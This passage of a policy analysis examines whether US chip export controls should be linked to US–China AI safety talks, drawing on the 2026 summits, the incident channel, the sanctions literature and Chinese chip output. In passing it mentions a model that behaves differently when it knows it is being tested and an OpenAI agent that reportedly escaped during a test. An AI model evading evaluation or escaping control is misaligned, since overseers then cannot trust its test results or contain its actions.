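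Washington has some reason not to say early which controls it would relax for an agreement. Beijing would treat that as an opening offer and ask for more, and American companies would start lobbying for the sales. Waiting does less harm than it might because the controls limit Chinese computing power in the meantime, but the offer of American chips loses value as Chinese ones improve. One option is to announce the conditions without opening negotiations. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments historically did not use export controls as bargaining chips but did adjust them when an adversary's behaviour changed. Washington could say that verified limits on dangerous AI would count as such a change.

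### Whether Beijing would believe the promise

China would also have to believe that Washington would ease the controls and not reimpose them on a pretext. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* says China knows the United States could cut off its chips at any time, and that a temporary pause in the controls does not change this expectation. Gewirtz says Chinese regulators were blocking purchases of Nvidia chips partly because they feared giving Washington leverage. Those regulators have more reason to refuse the chips when Americans describe them more openly as leverage.

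McGuire's plan avoids this difficulty because it promises China no chips. But China would have to trust Washington to limit American AI while American models were at least 18 months ahead and China had, in his words, "little leverage" to enforce the bargain. In a staged exchange of chips, by contrast, Beijing could stop complying if the deliveries stopped.

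## The view that safety talks can go ahead without chips

Chris McGuire wants safety talks to leave out export controls so that nobody can bargain them away. Others who are less attached to the controls also want to separate the subjects, because they fear that the dispute over chips will stop the governments from dealing with dangers to both countries. They think both countries would gain from warning each other about accidents and comparing ways to test models, so neither should need a concession on hardware in return. The two governments tried something close to this in the autumn of 2026.

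### Why the two subjects might be separable

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua University scholar who wants Washington to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, makes the main Chinese case for this view. *Beyond the AI Race* proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Xiao argues that a model can malfunction or invent a fact, and a rival who sees only the result may take it for a deliberate attack. Because AI systems act quickly, officials have little time to find out which it was. Each government therefore benefits if the other can tell a fault from an attack, however hard the two compete.

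*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells an 18 September 2026 CNN report of a mistake of roughly this kind. In its account, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. If the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing would have had to guess whether it was a blunder or a provocation, and both governments would have wanted a quick way to explain themselves.

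Xiao prefers small steps to a sweeping agreement. Xiao suggests emergency contacts, shared testing methods, exercises that simulate system failures, and a shared vocabulary for risk, none of which requires an American chip licence.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, reached a similar list from a different starting point. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview published before the May 2026 summit, he is mainly concerned with terrorists and criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both countries are possible targets, so he thinks they can act together without "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". He recommends three measures:

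- Non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, so that an attacker refused by one country's models cannot simply switch to the other's.
- Limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts that attackers use.
- Emergency channels for AI incidents.

Chan expected chips to remain a concern for Beijing. He thought Xi might use the summit to seek a "floor" under the competition, meaning some limit on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Chan's three measures would be useful whether or not Xi secured that limit.

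At a Brookings discussion on 6 October, after the governments had agreed to a dialogue, the American specialists kept their aims modest. Chan proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents already in the public record, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that technical exchanges could make both countries' models safer without binding either country to limits. One of his examples was how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework because the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

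Xiao means more by separation than the American negotiators do. The negotiators mean that the safety talks should not change the chip controls. Xiao also wants the controls not to disrupt the talks, which is why the timing of new restrictions matters in Xiao's other writing. Washington could keep the controls out of the negotiations and still disrupt the talks by imposing new restrictions at a bad time.

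### New York: chips excluded, alerts proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said by 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. On 20 September, he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing needs that equipment for its own chip industry.

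At the same meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more openness between the two leading AI powers. Stanciuc notes that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. That made it easier to keep chips out of the discussion, since a government that promises only to pass on warnings gives up little and has little reason to ask for anything in return.

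Beijing did not respond immediately. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, while Xinhua mentioned neither the proposal nor chips. Huxiu's commentator suspects that the near-boarding of the cargo ship prompted the new channel, because CNN's report came out two days before the talks. Neither government has linked the incident to the channel, and Bessent had announced his openness to such talks before CNN's report. But American officials would have known of the mistake since the spring, so it may still have influenced them.

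Only the agenda kept chips separate from AI safety in the New York talks. China had sent no one from its Commerce Ministry to the AI talks in Geneva in 2024. In New York, the men discussing AI also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, and they could easily have moved from alerts to chips. Greer's exclusion of chips lasted because neither side broke it in public.

### What both governments agreed in Washington

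Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published its account that night, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, none of which mention chips. Both accounts describe plans for a dialogue between the governments on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also confirmed faster work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

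The two texts differ in small ways. The White House gave the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" and the Chinese text gave it as "in November 2026", so only the Chinese wording requires a meeting in that month. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text still used "AI". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious whenever only Washington reports an agreement.

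Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Huxiu adds that the governments had not agreed on who decides whether an event seriously threatens national security, and that China did not want either side to set the threshold alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

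Some Chinese commentators asked for a more demanding system than the one Bessent had described. In October the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian proposed three directions for the November talks: defining and grading major risks, writing rules for reporting incidents, and giving more countries a voice in AI governance. The reporting rules would cover deadlines, the information to share and the consequences for a government that failed to report. The account had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, but its list is not an official agenda. The list suggests that Beijing wants things other than chips from these talks.

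### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the upcoming Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

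Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. BigGo Finance, a financial news site, reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it did not list any. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but they did not go into what the word meant. Until one of the governments publishes the terms, "minimum guardrails" is best understood as an intention to set some rules.

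The more specific result, according to Bessent, is an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, under which no "major military operation" could begin without a human. Unlike the first version, this rule might not cover a drone choosing a target. Beijing has published no matching text, and nine days after the meeting Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

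If Beijing confirms it, the agreement would go well beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would still permit some dangerous mistakes. American officers had read the false report about the cargo ship and ordered the operation, so humans were involved throughout. One analyst prevented the boarding by deciding to check the evidence, and a rule that only requires a human to be present does not guarantee such a check.

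Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that American companies needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In practice, Washington separates safety talks from chip policy by holding the talks while keeping its controls. The announcement of the remote-access rule three days before the meeting fitted that approach. China's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

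There is no public sign that a separate round of the AI dialogue took place in November. Huxiu had expected one in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met there, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it. Washington could also count the presidents' own conversation as the next round, which would satisfy the wording "by November". But the presidents could not have settled who answers an alert, or how quickly, in an hour that also had to cover trade, farm goods and oil shipments. Sheehan had hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue, and there is no evidence yet that it did.

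Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted by AsiaOne, thinks the delay suits Beijing, whose goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says China has learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. These remarks concern the whole US–China relationship, but they could apply to the AI channel, which exists on paper and has no known staff. If Beijing is stalling, keeping chips out of the talks limits what Washington loses, because it has made no chip concessions in exchange for them. China may not be responsible for the delay, since neither government has published a plan for the channel.

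### Measures that need no hardware

Alerts are the easiest measure to separate from chips, because a government can gain from sending one even if it gets nothing back. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and attacked American computers, Beijing would want Washington to know that nobody had ordered the attack. Sending an alert embarrasses the sender and may reveal a weakness that the other side can exploit, but more chips would not lessen either problem. The unsettled details, such as thresholds, deadlines and staff, do not involve hardware either.

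Testing practices are nearly as easy to share. A laboratory that learns how to detect when a model behaves well only during tests can use the method on its own models, whatever chips it trained them on. Sharing test results is harder, because a full account of what an unreleased model can do would show rivals how far ahead or behind they are, and details of its hacking skills could help an attacker. Officials can avoid most of these risks by working with released models, much as Chan suggests starting with public incidents.

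Rules on releasing models are less certain to stay separate from chips. Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Neither testing before release nor a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models requires American chips. But Chinese developers publish weights far more often than their leading American competitors, so a ban would affect them more. Beijing might want something in exchange, and chips would be an obvious request. Sebastian Mallaby expects this and calls easier chip controls a "sweetener". Chan's guidelines avoid the problem by being non-binding, but this means a company can ignore them.

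### Measures that run into chips

A limit on training is different because a country that obeys it gives something up and gains only if its rival obeys too. Each side would therefore want to verify compliance, mainly by checking the other's computing power. At full speed, about 8,000 H200s could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and several Chinese internet companies each have more than that. Inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to account for clusters as small as a single company's recent purchases, which would require knowing how many chips China has and where they are.

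The cap would also revive the argument about fairness. Even if both countries accepted the same maximum for one training run, American companies could do more runs below it and serve more users, because they have more chips. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask why China should accept a cap on its models while the United States also restricted its access to chips, and Greer could not answer them without discussing the export controls.

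Inspections of data centres would bring up chips even sooner. An inspector who counts accelerators will see what kind they are, and some Chinese data centres may contain smuggled Nvidia chips or Huawei chips made with parts obtained through front companies. The inspector's safety records would then be evidence for American export enforcement. Beijing would be very unlikely to admit inspectors unless Washington promised not to use their findings this way, and that promise would itself be a concession on export controls. If the inspections were mutual, Washington would also have to let Chinese inspectors examine data centres that use the chips it refuses to sell to China.

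These difficulties do not count against Xiao's or Chan's proposals, which deliberately stop short of binding limits. But the September agenda cannot expand into an agreement to restrain AI development through technical steps alone. Before negotiators could verify such an agreement, they would have to decide what happens to the chips they find.

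## Does denying chips make China more or less willing to cooperate?

If denying chips blocks cooperation, as Chinese officials suggest, AI risk talks should stall after Washington tightens the controls and advance after it eases them. If denial leads China to negotiate, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggests, the talks should advance after tightening, and Beijing should lose interest after easing. If the talks depend mostly on other things, their timing should have little to do with chip policy.

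Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments often think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomacy tends to treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, new chip restrictions would make China less willing to cooperate by destroying the trust it wants before signing anything. But Xiao also thinks the two countries can cooperate on accident reports and crisis contacts without much trust. On this account, denying chips should make binding agreements harder to reach, with less effect on a hotline.

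### The record since October 2022

The table lists the main changes in chip policy and what happened in AI risk talks in the six months after each. "Progress" means a meeting, an agreement to meet or a joint statement on AI risks, including one made at a wider gathering.

| Change in chip policy | Direction | Progress within about six months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first chip controls | Tighter | None |
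| 17 October 2023: second round of controls | Tighter | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks (November); Biden and Xi agree to open AI talks (15 November) |
| 11 November 2024: TSMC must stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers | Tighter | Lima statement on nuclear weapons (16 November) |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter | None |
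| 9 April 2025: H20 ban | Tighter | None |
| 14 July 2025: H20 ban reversed | Looser | None |
| 29 September 2025: subsidiaries rule, suspended from the Busan truce of 30 October | Tighter, then looser | None |
| 8 December 2025: Trump approves H200 sales | Looser | Trump and Xi agree to resume AI talks (May 2026) |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | Tighter | "Minimum guardrails" and an understanding on military AI (19 November); the six months run to May 2027 |

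Progress followed three of the six tightenings and one of the two easings, excluding the subsidiaries rule, which Washington imposed and gave up within five weeks. Both are half, so neither prediction does better.

Small changes in timing would also change the count. With a limit of seven months instead of six, the Busan suspension would count as a second easing followed by progress. The Lima statement counts for the November 2024 order and not for the December rule only because it fell in the three weeks between them. The September 2026 agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, the most concrete so far, is left out because it came nine months after Trump approved the H200.

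Even if progress had followed both easings and none of the six tightenings, the pattern would have been suggestive at best. Two successes placed at random among the eight episodes would both fall on the easings one time in 28, and that figure assumes the episodes were independent, which they were not.

### Whether Washington wanted to talk

A bigger problem with the table is that talks need both governments to be willing. In October 2022, ChatGPT had not yet come out and neither government was pressing for talks on AI risk. Relations then worsened for an unrelated reason in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing.

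The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025, although Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July and suspended the subsidiaries rule in the autumn. This is almost no evidence about whether easing controls makes China more willing to hold AI talks, because the new administration did not want them, as Julian Gewirtz said. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that a second Trump administration might suspend the AI talks altogether. The Chinese commitments announced after Busan in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) dealt with matters such as fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers.

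In the four remaining episodes (October 2023, November 2024, December 2025 and November 2026), Washington wanted AI talks at the time or soon afterwards. It tightened chip controls in three of them and eased them in one, and progress followed each time. Washington's interest therefore predicts the talks better than its chip policy does. This result is tentative because the talks themselves are part of the evidence that Washington was interested.

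Between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the Lima summit that November, China was slow to cooperate on AI while Washington was keen. A week after Geneva, governments at an AI summit in Seoul issued a statement on AI safety, which China did not join, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). The two governments discussed a second round of their own talks that August but never held it. If the chip controls were making China less willing to cooperate, we would expect to see it in this period, but China might equally have been waiting to see who won the American election.

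The one easing of controls that was followed by progress is no easier to interpret. Trump approved the H200 in December 2025 and the presidents agreed to resume AI talks five months later, but Beijing was keeping most of the chips out, so it is unlikely to have agreed to the talks in return for them. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the May summit as another step in six months of mutual de-escalation. The H200 decision and the AI talks may both have resulted from that de-escalation. The push to put AI on the summit agenda also seems to have come from Washington, as Matt Sheehan thought.

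Each side has since offered a self-serving explanation for the talks, saying that the other needed them more. Bessent credits the American lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said in July 2026 that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

### The Lima statement

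In Lima, Biden and Xi committed to keeping humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment alone in 2022. In May 2024, RSIS notes, a State Department official publicly urged China to match it. The growth of China's arsenal made the request more pressing. RSIS cites an estimate that the arsenal rose from 410 warheads in 2023 to about 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 for the United States.

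Xi agreed to the statement five days after the order to TSMC took effect and 13 months after the second round of controls. This refutes the strongest form of the Chinese argument, that Beijing cannot cooperate on AI while Washington denies it chips. It is much weaker evidence that denying chips makes China more willing to cooperate. The statement is one sentence, with no inspections and no limit on AI development, and it is hard to see why Chinese leaders would want to hand a nuclear decision to software. If denying chips had given Washington leverage, Xi would probably have conceded something he wanted to keep.

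Washington issued the December 2024 controls about two weeks after the Lima summit. The following day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it did not withdraw from the Lima statement. In October 2025, it answered the subsidiaries rule with rare-earth controls. China has usually retaliated against export controls with its own, probably because restricting minerals hurts American companies and cancelling a meeting on AI does not.

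### When Beijing does suspend talks

China is willing to break off one set of talks over a different dispute. On 17 July 2024 its foreign ministry announced that it had suspended talks with Washington on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. The ministry blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had spoiled the atmosphere for the talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three military exchanges and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change.

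These cases confirm that Beijing uses linkage, and in both it announced the suspension and gave its reason. It has never publicly suspended AI talks over chips, although Washington has given it several occasions to do so. In November 2022, five weeks after the first chip controls, Xi agreed with Biden to resume the climate cooperation he had broken off over Taiwan.

Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than chips do, so the comparison has limits. Beijing also had little to lose by giving up the arms talks, which Washington wanted in order to learn more about a nuclear build-up that China prefers to keep secret. China may want the AI talks for its own reasons. In Hass and Chan's interview before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan thought Xi might seek an official dialogue on military AI to reduce the risk of miscalculation, even though neither side would accept binding limits. A government that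 wants a dialogue for its own reasons will tolerate a lot before leaving, but it might still leave over a much harsher measure, such as a complete cut-off of chipmaking equipment and spare parts.

Beijing can also drag its feet without announcing anything, and outsiders would find that hard to tell from ordinary delay.

### Guardrails three days after new curbs

The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 is the closest thing on record to a direct test, because it came three days after the remote-access rule. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule, Ganglani reported. Xi still used the meeting to urge the two countries to coordinate on AI safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

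The rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, too late to change what China wanted from the talks, and officials had presumably prepared most of the meeting by then. The meeting therefore shows only that Beijing did not walk away when provoked. Beijing also gave up little by staying, since the "minimum guardrails" have no published terms.

Neither government has announced that the working-level round of AI talks due that month took place, which may be a sign of damage. Beijing's past practice suggests that it would have said so if it had withheld the talks in protest. But a quiet postponement would also go unannounced, and the next few months should make clearer what happened.

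Some of the resistance to closer cooperation in 2026 came from the United States, which controls the chips. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing called the same dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), though it could praise the dialogue without conceding anything in it. Still, even if China had dropped every objection to the chip controls, it would not have got a binding agreement from the Trump administration.

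### Safety measures inside China

If denial made Chinese leaders stop caring about AI safety, or think that they could not afford it, this should show in what they do at home. Instead, China added safety measures throughout the period of the controls:

- July 2024: a Communist Party plenum resolves to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the translation that Siddiqui and colleagues use.
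- September 2024: a national standards committee publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and ways to reduce them.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Huawei, sign a set of AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to test their models for dangerous behaviour.
- February 2025: Chinese research institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries.
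- September 2025: the standards committee issues a second version of its framework, with more on the loss of human control over AI.

The 2024 framework mentions the controls, but not as a reason to hold back on safety. It lists the supply chain among the risks of AI and warns that some countries may use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. It therefore treats American export policy as an AI safety problem. The company commitments cover matters such as testing, data security and transparency, but not export controls. The association, which presents itself as China's representative in international exchanges on AI safety, was set up two months after a new round of controls. This suggests that those controls had not persuaded Beijing to stop talking to foreigners.

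Siddiqui and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using 44 government and company documents from the two countries that they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. Most had been published since the start of 2023. They left out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own public. They found that Chinese and American institutions were describing similar dangers after two rounds of chip controls, with at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The method has weaknesses, though. About twice as many of the documents were Chinese as American, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed.

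Being put on the US Entity List did not make the Chinese AI company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, turn against safety work. The company signed the safety pledges that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The US government listed it in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. According to Xiao, its co-founder Tang Jie was still speaking publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment in 2026. Xiao also writes that one of Z.ai's open models helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped during a test, though Z.ai may have played no part in this, because anyone can download the model.

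None of these measures required American cooperation, and Beijing had its own reasons for them, including political control over what chatbots say and the wish to sell Chinese AI abroad. They are good evidence that denying China chips has not stopped its work on safety, but they give little reason to expect that it would accept limits written jointly with Washington.

### What research on economic pressure suggests

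Political scientists have much larger samples of economic pressure to work with. Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007), in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and then multiplied them:

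success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

Of the 204 cases, 70 (34 percent) succeeded, meaning they scored at least 9 out of 16. The success rate was 51 percent when the aim was a modest change of policy and 31 percent when it was to weaken the target's military power. An incident channel resembles a modest change of policy, but the chip controls themselves belong with the attempts to weaken a military.

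Robert Pape thought this estimate of the overall success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes reported among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, about 4 percent of all the cases. He found that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others. In eight the target had never conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that Pape was asking sanctions to work alone, when governments normally combine them with other pressure. Most sanctions fail by either estimate.

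Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that a country which expects more conflict with the sanctioning state will concede little, because a concession weakens it in the next dispute and invites further demands. An ally worries less about this and concedes more. Sanctions therefore work worst against adversaries, the targets governments are most willing to sanction. Drezner tested the argument with statistics and case studies. In one case study, American pressure persuaded South Korea, an ally, to give up a plan to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant in the 1970s, while North Korea froze its nuclear programme in 1994 only after the United States offered it reactors and fuel oil.

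The United States and China clearly expect more conflict with each other, so Drezner's theory predicts that chip denial will get small concessions from Beijing at most. The record fits that prediction. The expectation of conflict would also make Beijing wary of any bargain that left the United States relatively stronger, however attractive the chips on offer.

William Long's *Economic Incentives and Bilateral Cooperation* (1996) uses case studies to argue that offering access to trade and technology can win political cooperation, partly because companies and officials in the receiving country benefit and then want the arrangement to last. Long studied only a few selected cases, so his work cannot provide a success rate to compare with Hufbauer's. The mechanism also does not fit China neatly, because internet companies that want Nvidia's chips would gain from easier sales but Huawei and other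 domestic chipmakers would lose, and Beijing has mostly sided with the chipmakers.

All this research applies only loosely to the chip controls. Sanctions of the kind Hufbauer and Pape counted usually come with a demand that the target can meet to end them. Washington has not publicly tied the chip controls or their easing to any Chinese step on AI safety, so relief did not depend on whether Beijing cooperated.

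### How much the record can settle

China signed declarations, opened talks and agreed to an incident channel while the chip controls were in force, so denial does not make cooperation on AI impossible. The presidents agreed to resume the talks in May 2026 after Washington had eased the controls over the winter, so Washington does not have to tighten them first to get China to negotiate. This record is consistent with denial making China somewhat less willing to cooperate, somewhat more willing, or neither.

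More cases of the same kind would not help much. Washington chooses when to change the rules, sometimes with a summit in mind, so the timing is not random. The controls have also been in force for the whole period, so the record can show how Beijing reacts when they get a little tighter or looser, but not how it would behave without them. This matters for Bessent's argument in particular, because he credits the size of the American lead, which a single rule hardly changes within six months.

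Every agreement so far has also required little of either side. Under both Xiao's account of trust and Drezner's theory, denying chips should matter most when China is asked for a major concession, such as accepting inspections or a cap on training, and Washington has not yet asked for either. An American official who wants an alert channel can reasonably ignore the chip dispute, apart from avoiding a needless provocation the week before a meeting. But Lima and Shenzhen don't show that China would limit its own AI programme despite the chip controls, because Beijing gave up nothing there that it is known to have wanted.

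## How much American chips are still worth to Beijing

Offering China more chips would gain Washington little if China could get the same computing power elsewhere. A licence to import an H200 is worth the difference between that chip and the best alternative, reduced by the risk that Washington later withdraws the licence. If Huawei sold as many equally good accelerators as China wanted, the licence would be worth nothing. Export control officials call this problem "foreign availability". According to Rhodium Group, it was traditionally a reason not to restrict a product that buyers could already find in the target country, but the Biden administration gave it little weight.

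The argument that American leverage is declining relies on the same idea. Chinese chipmakers supply more of their home market each year, so Washington has less to offer and should trade the controls soon if it means to trade them at all. Researchers at Fudan University write that many analysts see the Chinese industry entering a "scaling phase", and that export controls are not a long-term solution for the United States.

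### What China makes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, most of them far more powerful. Measured by total computing power, Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June of that year the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, McGuire writes, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI made its estimate of 800,000 after the year had ended, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably depends on which chips count as Chinese. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese buyers stockpiled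 about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) just before the United States restricted it. Many of Huawei's 2025 accelerators therefore contained a Taiwanese die and Korean memory. Huawei could sell these accelerators that year, but counting them overstates what China could make alone.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. On that assumption, the other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, together add only about a quarter to Huawei's output.

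Estimates of the domestic share of China's market also conflict. Fudan's researchers say Chinese accelerators made up more than 41 percent of shipments in 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce, which gives Chinese suppliers 46 percent and chips designed in-house by Chinese internet companies another 20 percent. That leaves 34 percent for foreign suppliers in 2025, which TrendForce expects to fall to 21 percent in 2026. The two estimates of the domestic share are fairly close if Fudan's excludes the internet companies' own chips, but its researchers don't say whether it does. TrendForce also measures the market for AI servers, while Fudan cites chip shipments.

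Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* make the bolder prediction that foreign chips will almost disappear from China. Huawei's Eric Xu claims the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency, though. When Beijing leaves H200s unused in Hong Kong, the domestic share rises even if Huawei makes no extra chips, and Chinese companies have less computing power. A share of sales inside China also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

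### Yields, memory and tools

A chip factory prints many dies on each silicon wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects occur at random, the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for one Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same formula gives about 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Although it rests on an assumed 70 percent, the calculation suggests why Huawei made the 950 smaller, and on paper weaker, than the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei must rely much more on SMIC for the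 950.

Sources disagree about whether SMIC has enough factory capacity. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought this could supply tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. In July 2026 a contributor to a Chinese business site described a fierce struggle for the same capacity. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei's share at 43 percent and Cambricon's at 11 percent, with about 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing in total. Both accounts could be right if SMIC has room for all of Huawei's accelerators but smaller designers struggle to get any capacity.

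Memory limits Huawei more than dies do. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has changed its designs to cope with the shortage. Half of its 2026 accelerators are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory.

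Recent reports on Chinese HBM are mixed. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker yet had large volumes of HBM, although Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming a supplier. This casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 Ascend chips this year. Two days later, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would present a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' mass-produced chips. The design could matter a great deal later, but Huawei still needs someone to manufacture it in quantity.

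Restrictions on chipmaking tools hold back China's production of both dies and memory. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, the Nvidia generation now following Blackwell. Even with unlimited memory, Huawei would need about twice as much silicon to get the same number of transistors.

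### Ten licences against a year of Huawei's output

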